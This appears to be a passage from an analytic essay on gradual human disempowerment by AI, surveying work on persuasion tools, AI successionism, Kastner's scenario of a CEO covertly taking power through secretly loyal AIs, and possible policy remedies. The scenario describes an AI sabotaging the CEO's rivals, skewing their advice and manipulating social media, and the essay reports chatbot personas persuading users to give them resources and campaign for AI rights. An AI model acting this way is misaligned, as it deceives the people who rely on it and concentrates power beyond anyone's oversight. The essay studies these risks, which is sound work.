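The two routes differ in intention, speed and reliance on persuasion, but these features can vary independently. The online essay *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, for example, considers AI systems with unusual values that gradually shift human values through persuasion and cultural influence. Such systems could greatly affect the future without ever taking over the world.

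The persuading AI may have no aims of its own. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses systems that people would use to promote whatever conclusion they chose. It opens with a comment in which Wei Dai imagined entering a conclusion and a target audience and getting back the most convincing arguments. Part of this now exists, since the models in the 2025 political experiments argued for whichever position the researchers assigned. Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow and defences to improve too, so that people's collective reasoning would deteriorate but not collapse.

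In the discussion below the post, Kokotajlo imagined a group that programs a persuasion tool to make people want as many paperclips as possible, tries it on themselves as a joke and is convinced. They keep using it so that they won't change their minds, and set out to conquer the world. Humans do all the planning and fighting, but for a goal that the tool gave them. He considered this very unrealistic, and thought it more plausible that people would use persuasion tools to become more devoted to an ideology they already held. Another reader thought that ideologies might then become harder to leave, which would make it harder for people with different ideologies to cooperate. That would matter for gradual disempowerment, because a country or company that wants to limit its use of AI needs its rivals to do the same.

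An ideology can also spread without anyone designing it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) suggests that successionism, the view that the replacement of humanity by AI is desirable, heroic or inevitable, spreads because it relieves a painful tension. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but want to believe they are doing good. Others feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Successionism lets them see the outcome they fear as progress. It borrows from older ideas, such as the claim that humans are too cruel or stupid to deserve the future, or the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children".

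AI systems can spread parts of successionism themselves. Kulveit argues that chatbot personas gain attention and resources if they claim to be conscious or form close bonds with users, while AI companies have an incentive to train them to seem harmless and content. Some GPT-4o personas in ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Small acts of persuasion like these can add up to a movement without anyone planning it. If successionism became popular, it could weaken resistance to gradual disempowerment by making the loss of human influence seem welcome.

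One reader objected that many people reach successionist views by reasoning about consciousness, ethics and the long-term future. The reader argued that explaining beliefs by the comfort they bring comes close to attacking the people who hold them, and works just as well against people who worry about AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that people can find impressive arguments for almost anything in subjects this difficult. He accepted that genuine reasoning explains some of successionism's spread, but guessed that it doesn't explain a large part.

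The dispute is hard to settle with the available evidence. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so his theory predicts more successionists among them than among nurses, for example. But they also spend more time thinking about the subject, so the reader's explanation predicts the same.

In another scenario, Kastner's (2025) *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the one who gains power is a human, a chief executive who secretly makes his company's AIs loyal to him in 2027. The scenario assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that others can't reliably check those goals, that one company is well ahead, and that its chief executive wants power. Members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, provided that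 AI itself doesn't take over. Kastner describes the scenario as one of a few that seem about equally likely.

The chief gains his secret advantage within weeks, but his public rise is slow. By late 2028 his AI is writing his speeches, advising him on his appearance and telling him what to post online. Other ambitious people rely on the same AI, which gives them slightly worse advice and sometimes sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also influences what people see on social media, where flattering stories about him do unusually well. An ally wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him until he is making the president's decisions. An earlier draft had a military coup, but Kastner decided that an AI able to defeat the army could probably take power by subtler means.

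This is a case of power concentration, in which a few humans gain control over everyone else. It is as deliberate as decisive persuasion, but power shifts without any single decisive conversation or vote, and much of the public comes to accept the result as normal. It also depends on the kind of reliance seen in gradual disempowerment. The AI can easily favour the chief because his rivals already let it write their speeches and help make their decisions.

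One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation by an AI less politically skilled than the one in the story would make the CEO more than about ten times as likely to take over. A tenfold increase would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to roughly 1 in 100. The reader had little confidence in this estimate because it rested on a guess about how much social media algorithms can shift political power.

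Like everyone else who relies on the AI, the chief can't tell whether he can trust it. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to him would look the same from the outside as one that is using him until it can turn on him. He can't inspect its goals, and by the time he is running the country, almost everything he knows about the AI comes from the AI itself.

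## What could stop the gradual route

Suppose the chief executive in Kastner's scenario could check that his AI was loyal, and anyone else could also have an AI that reliably did what they wanted. AI takeover would then be much less likely, because it requires an AI with aims of its own. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with their critics mainly about whether gradual disempowerment would also become unlikely.

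### AI that does what its users want

When the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote online that he doubted this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make AI systems follow their designers' intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people already own capital and hold offices, and that a loyal AI could look after those interests cheaply and in detail. A company director could ask it whether a reorganisation would leave the board powerless, and vote against the plan if so. People's desire to keep their own power would be enough, even if they didn't cooperate or care about the public good.

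Greenblatt does worry that some people would use AI to take power from others. The critic who doubted that AI would push culture in any particular direction also expected power to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AIs. The critic assumed that developers could stop AIs from telling serious lies, that AIs wouldn't get strong property rights before people had good reason to trust them, and that countries would avoid a war that threatened humanity. Under those assumptions, a politician could win votes by promising to feed people instead of funding pointless AI projects. But the critic accepted that if any of the assumptions failed, the feedback loops in the paper would make the damage hard to undo. The co-author who replied expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first.

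In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how humans might keep power over the economy, culture and the state. If AIs earn no wages, everything they produce becomes income for the humans who own them. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new AIs could push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them at more than half. Humans would still have most of the money, so they could shape culture by paying for what they liked. Davidson says only dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies. He doesn't see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power if truthful AIs were warning them of that outcome.

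Davidson guessed that all humans losing power, even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He still takes parts of the paper seriously. He thinks markets could shift influence from most people to a few owners and officials without anyone plotting to seize it. He also finds it conceivable that competition would make people rely on AIs that don't seek power but don't quite serve them either.

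Davidson also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, accepts much of this. In an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, he said that a good future probably involves AI making most decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if the AI asked them.

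Davidson argues that because the process is gradual, people can leave much of the work until the problems appear and they have better AI to help. A coup would not give them that chance. Slight misalignment might also not last long, since millions of AIs, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human, could spend years trying to fix it. This is a good reason to work on coups first, but a weaker reason to delay work on gradual disempowerment, because people may have less influence left by the time they want to respond. They may also have less time than they expect. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a much faster loss of control.

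### Whose wishes the AI would follow

In a reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit said that the disagreement depends partly on what people mean by alignment. If an aligned AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, he thinks everyone could still lose influence. He would agree with Davidson if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he expects the AIs that run institutions to serve those institutions, which are less aligned with people than they seem.

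If an AI that runs a government is loyal to the state, politicians may end up signing whatever it puts in front of them. If it is loyal to one person, such as the US president, the country has moved from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asked why politicians in the first case wouldn't see what was coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit thinks leaders of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it. A minister who tried to rein in the AI would still need to win the next election and keep up with other countries.

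Owning shares in AI companies, or receiving money from a tax on them, has a similar weakness because both depend on a state that enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson replied that this is just as true today. But as Duvenaud pointed out to 80,000 Hours, someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. If nobody would pay for their labour, they would struggle to recover. Ordinary investors may also miss the fastest-growing companies. Duvenaud gave the example of Anthropic and xAI, whose shares they couldn't buy. Anthropic has since moved towards a public listing, filing an amended S-1 in November 2026, but earlier investors have already had much of the growth.

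People might not control money that others collect in their name. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in those duties and could spend the proceeds. The office still carries the king's title, but he now has almost no say in the duties or in how the money is spent.

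Duvenaud says England's landed aristocrats knew many of the entrepreneurs who overtook them but, as far as he understands, still ended up a little poorer while the country became much richer. So owning most of an old economy doesn't guarantee a share of a new one. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, which makes them a better precedent for power concentration than for the disempowerment of everyone. They also had no AI to advise them on what to invest in.

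A reader of Davidson's post challenged the comparison with kings, pointing out that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way knowing what might happen if they refused. The reader thought this history looked more like a violent AI takeover of some countries, followed by the surrender of the rest.

### Whether a loyal AI for everyone would be enough

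A defender of the paper described the remaining disagreement with Greenblatt using a simple model. Two groups of humans and AI compete for power. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The defender expected the group without the restriction to win. Greenblatt replied that with aligned AI the restriction would be almost no disadvantage, because the AI could compete just as hard and let its humans decide later what to do with what it gained.

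If alignment is unsolved, staying in charge puts a group at a greater disadvantage. Suppose the careful group starts somewhere between three months ahead and three months behind, with every position equally likely, so it has an even chance of winning. If it spends a month on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, and its chance falls to one in three. If that month has an even chance of producing an aligned AI, the group's humans have a one in six chance of ending up in control. Greenblatt treats the month as a one-time delay. If each new generation of AI required another month, the group's chances would keep shrinking.

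The groups could also use their AIs to negotiate. One of the paper's co-authors thinks the crux is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Davidson expects them to get easier, partly because few companies and countries would need to agree and they would deal with each other repeatedly. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people can see a war coming and still make it more likely by trying to prevent it. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, largely because he expects competition to win. Researchers haven't settled the question in theory. For a workshop he helped organise, one researcher described how competition between states limits their spending on citizens' welfare, and another offered a model in which two rival powers both keep spending heavily on it.

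People would also need access to loyal AIs. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but Duvenaud fears that governments would also stop it from helping citizens organise against the government, and keep the fully obedient versions for themselves. Some customers might not want a truthful AI. Making the best case he could for the paper, Davidson imagined people choosing AIs that flattered them, and companies dropping truthful ones that made the companies look bad. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

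If everyone had a loyal AI, most presidents and large shareholders would probably not give away power by mistake. A loyal AI would do less for someone with no savings and no job. It could explain how they were losing influence and negotiate well for them, but they would have little to offer the other side. Greenblatt doesn't think the typical person should find his argument reassuring.

### Public resistance

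People with little bargaining power can still vote, protest and break machines. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for largely leaving this out. The feedback loops they describe only make disempowerment worse. Jedlička argues that a realistic account would include loops that slow the process down. For example, workers who lose their jobs might organise and push a government into restricting AI.

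Workers have often resisted new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, rose up against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that skilled professionals like these may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. People may also act before AI has replaced them, because they expect it to. He uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. He expects the results to vary by region, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese state has more control over companies.

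The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on one system spreads to the others, as when companies lobby governments. But pressure can also spread the other way. Angry voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily, leaving them less to spend on lobbying. The paper gives little reason to think the companies would always win.

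But resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may come out stronger and delay change for decades. Resistance also works best while employers and governments still need people. Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and honked for weeks to protest a vaccine rule. If the trucks had driven themselves, the protesters would have had nothing to block the streets with.

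AI already faces organised opposition. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. It also reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

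These votes count against the idea that the public will do nothing. But the opposition might fade if companies paid for their own power and used less water. A company that loses a vote in one town can also look for another town that wants the tax revenue. And the votes do little to limit who uses AI, because a firm in a town that has blocked a data centre can still replace its accounts department with software running in another state.

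Later that month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI could soon be improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

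The speech shows that a head of government takes the loss of control seriously, but it doesn't bind anyone. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. That makes sense for a country worried about falling behind, but it lets other countries delay British law by refusing to agree. Officials could also satisfy a rule on human oversight by approving whatever the AI recommends.

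Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human control and then find that they have no workable way to slow automation. Even a disaster might not unite the public behind them. He told 80,000 Hours that after Covid, some people thought health officials had done too little and others far too much. An AI disaster could likewise leave half the public demanding tighter controls and the other half looser ones.

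### What governments could do

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy: measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning society's systems as a whole. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to measure because a minister who uses AI to make better decisions can look much like one who has stopped making them. Some of the researchers who wrote the paper are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would turn its claims into questions precise enough for experts to forecast the answers. Duvenaud warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that people would try to manipulate any measure that mattered. If governments tracked the human share of GDP, for example, hybrids of humans and AI might campaign to count as human.

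He is also helping to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930, and test how well they predict later headlines. Researchers could then apply the methods that worked best to current models and ask them what would happen under a particular policy. A politician might find it easier to defend a costly agreement if a forecaster that both sides trusted predicted disaster without it.

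Governments could limit AI directly, for instance by reserving certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps that need international coordination. A stopgap could still be useful, because if it kept people necessary for another ten years, their strikes and votes would carry weight for that long.

Davidson suggests that the state could strengthen people's position by taxing AI, giving everyone some of the money, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Someone with £500,000 invested at 4 per cent would receive £20,000 a year without waiting for the government to approve each payment. That would make them harder to threaten than someone on a monthly benefit, though a government that no longer needed them could still repeal the law or seize their investments.

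Workshop Labs, a start-up that Duvenaud advises, wants to give people control over their own automation. It plans to train personal AI assistants on their users' data, so that a worker whose assistant could do her job would own the assistant and collect its wages. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this advantage would probably be temporary, because a more capable general AI would eventually outcompete a copy of any one person. He also worries that helping everyone copy themselves could speed up the replacement of human workers.

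Aligning society's systems as a whole would mean getting economies, cultures and states to serve people even when those systems no longer depend on them. Rival countries would have to agree not to abandon that aim for a competitive advantage. AI might help to enforce such an agreement, for example if both sides gave military power to a system they could inspect. But Davidson points out that a country might refuse to let a rival's AI examine its own AI, for fear of giving away secrets. Duvenaud adds that AIs could take part in these arrangements more easily than people. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and he fears that good coordination will arrive only after they have lost most of their influence.

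Delaying much more powerful AI would allow more time to prevent gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud would support a general agreement to delay it, but he doubts that one is feasible and expects it would move most private development into government programmes. He thinks that if the people running such a programme stopped caring about the public, it would be harder to recover than if many companies were still competing.
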